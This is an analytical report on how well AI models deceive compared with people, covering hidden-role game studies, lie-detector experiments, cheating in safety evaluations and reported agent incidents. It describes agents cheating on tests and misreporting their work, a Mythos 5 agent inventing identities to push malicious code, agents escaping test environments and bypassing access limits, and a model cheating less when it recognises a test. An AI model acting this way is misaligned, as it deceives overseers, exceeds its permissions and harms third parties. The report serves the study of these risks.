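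Voice could change the comparison most, because it limits how many words the AI can deliver. The AI's average message of 294 words takes about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen for that long without interrupting. In text, a similar limit was enough to erase the AI's lead over coached debaters. Models might have other advantages in speech, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that video adds little to the persuasive effect of political messages. But on the phone, a model would lose the advantage of delivering several times as many words as a good human con artist.

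## Lying and concealment in games and experiments

Players of a hidden-role game are much harder to fool than the people in most persuasion trials, because they know someone is lying and can compare what each player says with how that player votes. A deceiver has to keep up a false identity in front of several suspicious listeners at once, which is closer to what the fraudster with the false invoice has to do.

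### What hidden-role games can measure

In Mafia, also known as Werewolf, a few players are secretly the mafia and know one another, and the rest are bystanders. Each night the mafia choose a bystander to eliminate, and each day the surviving players talk and vote somebody out. The bystanders win by voting out the whole mafia, and the mafia win once they make up half of the remaining players.

Games like this suit research on deception because the researchers know every player's role, the rules allow lying, and the side hiding its identity can hardly win without lying. Permission to lie matters because companies train their models to be honest, and researchers can't tell how well a model could lie if it refuses to.

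*Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf games in Chinese, points out that a player's role doesn't determine which of their statements are lies. A mafia member who says Ben has been quiet today may be telling the truth, and a bystander who accuses Ben may be mistaken rather than lying.

Winning, staying undetected, telling consistent lies and detecting other people's lies are also separate achievements, though studies often conflate them. Suppose Ann is in the mafia and claims to be a bystander. Her side may win because her partner played well, even if everyone knows she is lying. She may stay undetected by saying almost nothing, or tell a detailed story that stays consistent for three days and then lose to a lucky guess. She may also be good at spotting liars when she plays as a bystander but bad at lying.

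The largest test of how far these skills diverge uses Among Us, a game in which crewmates do tasks on a spaceship while impostors pretend to be crew and kill them. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, ran more than 8,700 games with 21 models and asked the players at fixed points what they believed about one another. When different models played against each other, their ratings as crewmates correlated at 0.81 with their skill at detecting impostors. Their ratings as impostors correlated at only 0.22 with their skill at deceiving, so deception skill accounted for about 5% of the variation in those ratings. Ranking models by their wins as impostors would therefore be a very poor way to tell which one deceives best.

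Other benchmarks now score the skills separately. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues) measures both producing and detecting deception in Werewolf. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) scores 12 models on how readily they betray others, how well they deceive and how accurately they accuse.

### Why results from Mafia and Secret Hitler conflict

Two studies that compared models with human players reached opposite conclusions. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026), ten copies of GPT-4o played 35 games of Mafia by text chat. GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of these games and of 28 games played by crowdworkers, all with the roles removed, and picked two players as the mafia. It caught at least one mafia member in 52.3% of the model transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones, and Kao and colleagues concluded that models were the better deceivers.

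Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, found nearly the reverse in Secret Hitler. Bauer concluded that models in the fascist roles failed to sustain their deception, and that games were about 40% shorter than human ones as a result. In the five-player version, three liberals face two fascists, one of whom is Hitler. Each round the players elect a president and a chancellor, who draw policy cards in secret and enact one. Because the draw is random, a fascist who enacts a fascist policy can claim to have had no choice. The fascists win by enacting six fascist policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three have been enacted. The liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler.

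| | Kao and colleagues | Bauer |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | GPT-4o | Five open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B |
| Other players | Copies of GPT-4o | Four bots that decide by simple reputation scores |
| Human games | 28, by crowdworkers | About 1,000, by experienced players |
| Judge of concealment | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Typical length of model games | 3 days | 8 rounds |

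The case for GPT-4o is weaker than it looks from the two percentages. The human games had slightly fewer players on average, so random guesses would have been right 40.3% of the time, compared with 37.8% in the model games. The detector beat guessing by 14.5 points on the model games and 18.3 on the human games, a gap of less than four points. Each game also counts in the average once for every day it lasted. Among the few games that reached a fourth day, the detector did better against the models than against people. With so few games, chance could easily explain the overall gap.

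GPT-4o also had an advantage because all ten players were the same model. A mafia member then sounds like everybody else by default, whereas people differ in how they write and a nervous liar may stand out. The GPT-4o players also wrote nearly 30,000 words per game, while the crowdworkers wrote about 430, in messages averaging six words. Kao and colleagues doubt that long transcripts confused the detector, because it became more accurate as it saw more days. But each extra day adds votes and eliminations as well as words, so this doesn't show that the detector works as well on long messages as on short ones.

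Bauer's data don't fit the conclusion about failed deception very well either. If failed deception had made the games short, players should have killed Hitler more often, but they killed him in 4% to 10% of the games with a model, compared with 14% of human games. Hitler's election as chancellor, a win for the fascists, ended 56% to 68% of the model games and about 50% of the human ones.

A simpler explanation for the short games is that models are too agreeable. They voted for proposed governments between 55% and 95% of the time, compared with 53% for people. Experienced players often reject governments to stall until someone they trust is in line. The bots probably mattered as well, since they cast four of the five votes. Most of the human games had seven players, and in games of that size Hitler doesn't know who the other fascists are. Game length is therefore a poor measure of how well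 the models lied.

Bauer's concealment score is more relevant. After every round, Llama 3.3 read what the tested model had said and done and guessed its role. It guessed correctly more often as the game went on. Models that reason before answering hid their roles worse than the others, partly because some of their private reasoning ended up in the public chat. The software sometimes cut off long reasoning before the marker that ends it, then posted it as speech. This ruined the deception, but the fault was in the software, and a developer could fix it without making the model any better at lying. Bauer gives no comparable score for people.

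One of these reasoning models, R1 Distill 70B, still won 97% of its games as Hitler. Hitler's best strategy is to act like the most agreeable liberal, which models tend to do anyway. An ordinary fascist has to manipulate the other players more actively. R1 Distill won 59% of its games in that role, close to the 58% for humans, while the other four models won between 24% and 48%. The human and model win rates are not directly comparable, because the people played against people and the models played against bots.

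More deliberate reasoning did not help Llama 3.3 with lying. Its win rate as an ordinary fascist fell by 23 points when Bauer told it to reason step by step before each action. Llama 3.3 also relied more on compliments and alliance-building when it played a fascist, while human players used much the same mix of techniques in every role, which gives opponents fewer clues to their role. This difference is only suggestive, because the model that labelled the techniques had low accuracy at the task.

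The two studies conflict much less when we consider these details. GPT-4o hid among copies of itself for about three days and was compared with online workers who typed six words at a time. Bauer's models had to explain a longer public record of votes and policies and were compared with human experts. In both studies, the liars became easier to identify as the record grew. Kao's detector caught at least one GPT-4o mafia member in 31% of games after the first day and 69% after the third. But human liars also became easier to catch, so this alone doesn't show that models are worse at keeping up a story.

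### Newer models in hidden-role games

Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025. Mirakhor's tests included three much stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. These were better than smaller commercial models at detecting impostors, influencing other players and giving alibis that matched what had happened in the game, but hardly any better at deceiving. Larger open-weight models were also better than smaller ones at detecting lies, but not at telling them.

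Stronger opponents explain part of this. When a model plays against copies of itself, getting better at detecting lies also makes its own lies easier to catch. Mirakhor found that the best detectors survived least well as impostors in such games. But deception also didn't improve with size when different models played each other, so stronger opponents can't be the whole reason.

The way models lie may be another reason. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) found that in 1,100 games of Among Us, models playing as impostors mostly equivocated and seldom told outright lies. They became more evasive under pressure from other players, but this rarely helped them win. A vague answer is safe because nobody can disprove it, but it also gives the other players no false story to believe.

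A model's results depend heavily on the other players. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) reduces Mafia to one mafia member, one detective who knows who the mafia member is, and one villager who has to decide whom to trust. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini won from 59 to 95 games out of 100, depending on which model filled the other two roles. Results from games between models therefore don't show how well a model would do against people, who may be suspicious of different things.

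Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, tested still newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7. They used an unusually demanding definition of deception, which requires the model to keep a false belief going over several turns and adapt what it says and does to protect it. They built 31 game scenarios in which this would help the model, told the models only to play to win, and recorded whether each model attempted the deception, carried it out and got the intended result.

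The five models attempted to deceive in 55% of the games that the judge could score. Far fewer attempts succeeded, with a marked drop at each stage, and Gu and colleagues conclude that models struggle to maintain a deception over several turns. Some of the drop may have other causes. Human reviewers found that models sometimes misunderstood the rules, and attempts at honest cooperation also failed often, partly because of how the scoring worked. The study also had no human players, so we can't tell how many of the same attempts would have succeeded if a skilled human liar had made them.

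### Rewriting statements to fool a lie detector

A liar in a hidden-role game has to choose a lie, word it and deal with its consequences. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, tested only the wording. Online participants and Llama 3.3 rewrote short personal accounts, some true and some invented, that a lie-detection program had already classified correctly. They had to change the program's verdict while keeping the meaning and roughly the same length. They had up to ten attempts per account and saw the program's verdict and confidence level after each one.

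| Task | Success rate, people | Success rate, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented account seem truthful | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true account seem deceptive | 52.2% | 4.2% |

People were equally good at making an account seem truthful and making it seem deceptive because they adjusted their changes to the goal. They added sensory detail and cut words about thinking to make it seem truthful, and did the opposite to make it seem deceptive. This matches a psychological theory that memories of real events contain more sensory detail than memories of invented ones. Llama 3.3 made the changes associated with truth even when it was supposed to make an account seem deceptive.

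Much of the model's success with invented accounts also came from rewriting alone. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it only to paraphrase the accounts, with no mention of lying, 35% passed as truthful on the first attempt, compared with 54% when they told it to make the accounts seem truthful. About two thirds of the first-attempt success rate therefore required no understanding of deception.

A fraudster mostly needs lies to seem true, and the model was far better than the human participants at making them seem so. This is good evidence for the old view that models word lies well. But the test supplied the lie, allowed no follow-up questions, and used a single program as the audience. The participants were paid £9 an hour and were not skilled writers or liars. The model's failure at the reverse task may still matter for longer deceptions, because somebody who knows what makes a statement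 suspicious can avoid it when planning a lie. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024, but it did better at this task than the newer Gemma 4, which Pfründer and colleagues also tested.

### Planning a lie and phrasing one

Phrasing a lie means finding words for a falsehood that someone else, or the situation, has already supplied, while planning one means choosing which false belief would be useful and making the target more likely to accept it. In the invoice fraud, writing a convincing email is phrasing, and sending two small invoices in the months before, so that the clerk gets used to the name, is planning.

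The distinction appears in Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. They had eight older models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, hold conversations with a simulated listener, and measured how far its beliefs moved from the truth:

belief misalignment = (distance from truth after − distance from truth before) / number of the speaker's messages

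Models that had not been told to deceive averaged 0.53 when they asked for charitable donations and 0.30 when they bargained over a set of items, on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models are worse at deception that requires planning than at deception that relies on rhetoric.

This is weak evidence for a general claim because it comes from one task. The bargaining task ranked highest on two other measures in the same study, the shares of false and deceptive messages. The models also became much more deceptive in bargaining when the researchers told them to deceive. The low score may therefore reflect how the models tended to bargain more than how well they could plan a lie.

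The formula can also miss the most carefully planned deceptions. For example, a buyer who starts out 50% sure about each of a house's five features has a total distance from the truth of 2.5. If five messages leave her 90% sure of the truth about four features and 90% sure of a falsehood about the fifth, the foundations, her distance falls to 4 × 0.1 + 0.9, or 1.3, and the seller's score is (1.3 − 2.5)/5, or −0.24. By this measure he has informed her, even though he told the lie that will cost her the most and the four truths probably helped her believe it.

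*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports a more direct test with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played an automated trading system that had received a confidential tip about a merger. One version of the instructions gave the model the goal of keeping its gains and explained that an honest report would forfeit them. Another version added a tactic, presenting the trade as the result of public analysis and leaving out the source. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. It should have made little difference if the models could easily have worked out the tactic from the goal and the circumstances.

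The gap remained when the models could reason first. It was 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen, measured just before they committed to an answer. This supports the view that models depend on someone else to supply the plan. But the models may have thought of concealment, held back because it was dishonest, and treated the explicit instruction as permission. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it measured what the models preferred to do, not whether they had thought of concealment.

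The models took some account of whether a lie could work. They were more likely to conceal the tip when the manager didn't already know about it, by 33 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. But the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded, and it almost disappeared in Qwen when the question was phrased negatively. In an exploratory comparison, telling the models to maximise returns made them slightly more likely to conceal the tip even when concealment would lose money. A planner would have become less likely to conceal it in that case, so the models may have been imitating a greedy trader instead of working out which choice would make more money.

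A liar also has to remember the plan. Shkolnikov told the models to secretly choose one of ten options and say only that they had chosen. When asked later, they gave answers spread across all ten, because nothing in the conversation had fixed a choice. When the instructions stated the secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. A model that writes its cover story in private notes should therefore be able to stick to it, while one without notes may invent a new story each time it is asked. The ability to lie consistently may depend as much on a model's scaffold as on the model itself.

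In one of Gu and colleagues' games, models attempted a deception that takes several steps. Players contribute to a shared fund over five rounds. When the researchers programmed the other players to give more after the tested model had been generous twice, models tried to use generosity as a false signal in 8 of 12 games, compared with 2 of 12 otherwise. This is simple planning, because the model has to give something up early to exploit the others later. Unlike a fraudster, though, the models didn't have to find the opportunity, because the researchers had made it obvious.

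These results suggest that recent models can plan short deceptions when the opportunity is obvious, but often fail to complete them. The results don't establish that people are better, because neither Shkolnikov's trading scenario nor Gu's games included human participants. Many people might also need a hint in the trading scenario. The experiments that did include people used older models, such as Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o.

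Mirakhor and Gu and colleagues also did not test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Including them might take more than rerunning the same games. Gu and colleagues used a Claude model as an opponent, but they did not test any Claude model's own behaviour, because of refusals.

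## What AI agents have done in real work and in reported incidents

In games and experiments, researchers choose the rules and usually supply the opportunity to plan or lie. Agents at work face situations that nobody designed, and their mistakes can cost people money or cause more serious harm. Their behavior there is evidence of whether the abilities measured in tests carry over to the real world, and of how they act when nobody has suggested a lie.

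This evidence has large gaps. If an agent ran a café for a year and profits rose by 10%, nobody could know how the owner would have done in the same year. Reports of misbehaviour rarely count the uneventful cases, so ten lies could come from a hundred conversations or ten million. Most of the records belong to AI companies, which decide how much to publish.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration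 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose before and after October 2025, rather than timing researchers with and without AI.

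| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests two reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could also mean that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that much less plausible.

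The index can't show what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, with the stated aim of not helping other developers move faster, and METR states that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. METR took no payment, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic while the two were in talks. A colleague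 without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Despite this independence, outside readers can't check the reasoning, and METR itself found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much a company's choice of words can matter. The public version described the speed-up from AI as substantial but still short of twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low,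 but thought the company had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold.

### From faster research to open-ended planning

Doubling the pace of progress would take much more than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, though she neither worked on METR's assessment nor saw the redacted evidence. A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods. If growth in compute hasn't sped up, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is:

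pace of new methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also run out of easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, though she warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

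Even a tenfold speed-up wouldn't require agents to do the most open-ended planning. Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours of a 40-hour week deciding what to investigate. If AI reduced the other 36 hours to almost nothing, she would work ten times as fast while still making those decisions alone. This is consistent with METR's assessment, which, according to Bot Mutiny, found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life".

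Agents can also save time even if they often fail. Suppose an agent succeeds 46% of the time, as OpenAI's did on real research tasks, and a researcher spends ten minutes handing over each three-hour task and checking the result. If she does the task herself whenever the agent fails, her average time falls from 180 minutes to 10 + 0.54 × 180, or about 107, which makes her about 1.7 times as fast. A large speed-up is therefore compatible with Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

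Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. If agents write longer code for the same job, the gain could be much smaller.

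Asking staff isn't reliable either. In May, METR (2026) judged that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier research had shown that people estimate such things badly. The same doubts apply to the informal reports of a twelvefold speed-up.

Controlled experiments now measure AI's benefits less reliably, because people are so used to AI that they resist joining the comparison group. In one METR study, developers proposed tasks from their own work, knowing they might have to do some without AI. One developer admitted to leaving out tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it (METR, 2026). Omitting such tasks makes an experiment underestimate how much AI helps.

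The largest project that agents have carried out is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September 2026, and Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. Work on that scale requires choosing subgoals and dropping the ones that fail. But people supplied the goal, which was very clear, and a program could check the proof. A mathematician also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The proof is therefore better evidence that agents can carry out a large search than that they can decide what to search for.

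### Cheating on tests

The best counts of unprompted dishonesty come from tests in which agents could take forbidden shortcuts. Breaking a rule becomes deception if somebody then believes that the agent did the work properly.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The models tested had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. Nobody prompted them to cheat. An automated monitor then read their reasoning and actions and flagged anything outside the rules.

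*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models and that all of them cheated in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, and AISI thinks the differences depend largely on how each company trains its models.

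If a shortcut had worked and gone unnoticed, AISI would have believed that the model could solve a task it couldn't. In the cases AISI counted, the deception lasted at most until the monitor or a human reviewer read the run. AISI knows of no cheating that has affected its published results, though cheating it didn't detect could have.

Constantin writes that most models would not admit to having done anything wrong, but AISI's own finding is weaker. When asked, the models did not reliably acknowledge their attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but called it permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. A model that sincerely thinks its shortcut was allowed is mistaken rather than lying. The models' written reasoning seldom shows whether they were mistaken or lying, because it often doesn't mention the shortcut.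 In some cases, however, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Cheating seems to be much rarer outside such tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's own report on Mythos Preview, reports that the company's automated monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. The same model cheated in 7.8% of AISI's runs. These figures are compatible because a completion is a single response, while one run may contain a great many, and because most everyday requests give a model no reason to cheat. The monitoring also counts only the dishonesty it detects.

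By December 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were cheating far less than their rivals. The AI safety firm Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9% (InternetUA, 2026, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*).

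One scenario shows how an agent can mislead people by saying nothing. An agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. That team would have assumed the file was safe until someone looked for it.

These figures compare companies with one another, so they can't show whether any company's models have improved. OpenAI's own test is better evidence of improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond the authorised target and GPT-6 Astra never did.

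A lower rate may also mean that a model has become better at recognising tests. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) ran a tentative experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, in an environment where Fable 5.2 was known to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added one line to tell it that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, whose rates were 57% and 53%.

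Fable 5.2 also misled the researcher, peralice, for a while. It seemed almost free of cheating on most of a larger benchmark, and when the automatic graders flagged some of its work, peralice read the model's explanations and concluded that the graders had bugs. A closer look showed that the graders were right. Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference materially changed what the code did. Comparing the explanations with the code was enough to expose this, but the explanations had already fooled a person who was looking for this kind of behaviour. This is a better example of skilled deception than anything in AISI's July results.

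### Incidents outside the test environment

The most elaborate case of unprompted deception happened during another of AISI's cyber tests, between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI had given agents a hard hacking challenge in a simulated network. To measure their full ability, it gave them internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name.

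The agent tried to convince the maintainer that the code was safe and that several independent people supported it. The maintainer refused to approve the code, so the attempt failed. A member of the public also became suspicious and opened the code only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The agent had therefore kept up its false identities for three days at most, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

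This is better evidence of planned deception than anything in the hidden-role games. The models in Shkolnikov's trading experiment were much more likely to conceal the tip when the instructions gave them the tactic, whereas AISI never told its agent to deceive anyone. The agent decided which false belief would be useful, took several steps to create it and changed its approach when people resisted. One agent left public messages, accounts and instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

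AISI can't yet say when the Mythos 5 agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought they were part of the exercise. If it thought everything was a simulation, its behaviour was closer to bluffing in a game of Werewolf. That would make the incident weaker evidence about its propensity to deceive, but the plan would have taken the same skill either way.

The behaviour was also uncommon. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. Errors in the instructions had led some agents to think that the challenge had no legitimate solution, which may have pushed them towards extreme methods. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they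 needed.

Outside researchers interpret the incident differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made this possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI systems, is more worried. Similar behaviour has appeared in several companies' models, although the companies have strong financial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell is right that AISI created the conditions, but this matters more for judging who is responsible than for judging what the agent could do. A person asked to test a network's security would still need some skill to invent several convincing fake colleagues.

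Other incidents were more serious as break-ins than as deceptions. InternetUA reports that in July, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. If nobody had found out, the testers would have credited the agents with solving problems whose answers the agents had stolen. This deception would have had real consequences, but most of the skill involved was in hacking.

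Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The only false statement Anthropic mentions in its summary of them was made to the models, in instructions saying that they were in a simulation without internet access. An error in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August, while collecting records for METR.

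Anthropic's search for more cases also gives a rare count of transcripts without incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After a fourth turned up, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, for a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, even though it includes one more incident, because most of the added transcripts came from work where such incidents were much less likely. Any claim that agents "rarely" misbehave therefore depends heavily on which transcripts are counted.

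### Misbehaviour in ordinary tasks

Everyday tasks are better evidence of what agents do by default than hacking tests, which almost encourage rule-breaking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action on real websites and systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have, accessed data that was behind a token or fee, and bypassed limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

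The cases described in detail arose in ordinary tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic attributes most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but real users give vague instructions every day.

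Earlier agents lacked persistence and gave up halfway through a job. An agent that looks for another route whenever the first is blocked will finish more tasks, but some of those routes will be forbidden. The October cases are therefore evidence of both better planning and poor judgement about limits.

The reported incidents contain much less deception. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites Axios, Claude got past a fee to collect total vote counts in Georgia for an internal statistics project, though nobody had asked it to. The state may have lost a fee, but the account doesn't mention anyone being misled. In October, Fortune reported a more likely case of deception, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders through a form on a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody, but Anthropic took about two months to detect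 and report it, even though the lie was crude.

Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier incidents. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot ask the organisations what they noticed and when.

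### Why caught lies are a poor guide to skill

People learn about a lie only if somebody catches it, and clumsy lies are easier to catch. Suppose agents tell 80 clumsy lies and 20 skilled ones, and reviewers catch 40 of the clumsy lies but only one of the skilled ones. The reviewers might conclude that 98% of the agents' lies are clumsy, when the true share is 80%.

Some lies are easier to check than others. In test scenarios, Anthropic has seen agents alter records, hide a code change and mislabel a transcript. An investigator can check each of these against a file. But if an agent gives a manager slightly slanted advice about which project to fund, there may be nothing to check it against, and the manager may never learn that the other project would have done better.

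Detection also depends on how hard people look. AISI found the fake identities through general security monitoring, which it hadn't designed to follow agents during a test. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected the system in use. Until such systems have been in place for a while, a rise in reported incidents could mean that agents are lying more or that companies are catching more of their lies.

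The frequency of lies is no better as a measure of skill. A model that lies in 1% of its tasks and never gets caught is a more skilled deceiver than one that lies in 60% and always gets caught. A skilled liar also has good reason to lie seldom, because each lie risks losing people's trust. A very low rate, like GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, could in principle come from an honest model or from one that cheats only where nobody is looking. Peralice's experiment suggests that the second possibility deserves testing, although it involved a different company's model. Training that punishes only the lies developers detect could make the problem worse, because the remaining lies would be the hardest to find.

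Records of human fraud have the same bias, since police files mostly cover con artists who got caught. It is therefore unfair to compare agents' known failures with the most famous human successes. A fairer comparison would give a professional fraudster and an agent the same target, the same false story and three days to establish it. The maintainer in AISI's incident turned down the agent, but might have turned down a skilled human too.

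## The delay between a capability and its misuse

People can direct agents to deceive others or break into computer systems, so agents can cause harm without misbehaving on their own. But people don't necessarily start misusing a model as soon as a test shows that it is capable of harm. For example, models can out-argue champion debaters, yet nobody has shown that one changed the result of an election. How much this lack of evidence should lower our confidence in the test results depends on what causes the delay.

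### How to date misuse

The misuse lag is the time from a capability's first demonstration in a test to its first documented harmful use. Between those two events comes public access, the date when anyone, including criminals, can use a model with that capability. Common use comes later and is harder to date. The lag therefore has two parts:

misuse lag = (public access − first demonstration) + (first documented harmful use − public access)

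Suppose a laboratory shows in January that its model can run a romance scam. A publicly available model reaches the same level in June, and police describe the first case in September. The lag is eight months, five before the public has access to such a model and three after.

If nobody has seen a capability misused, we know only that the delay is longer than the time since it was demonstrated. Leaving out such cases makes delays look too short. If researchers demonstrated five capabilities a year ago and criminals have since used two of them, after three and five months, the average known delay is four months, but the median for all five is more than twelve.

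Late detection makes lags look longer than they were. If the romance scams began in July, the lag was six months instead of eight. Such delays happen even inside AI companies. Anthropic, for example, took seven months to discover one of its own models' intrusions. Dating a capability from its first published test can make the lag look shorter than it was, because a company may have had a capable model for months by then.

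### Restricted access and the open-weight gap

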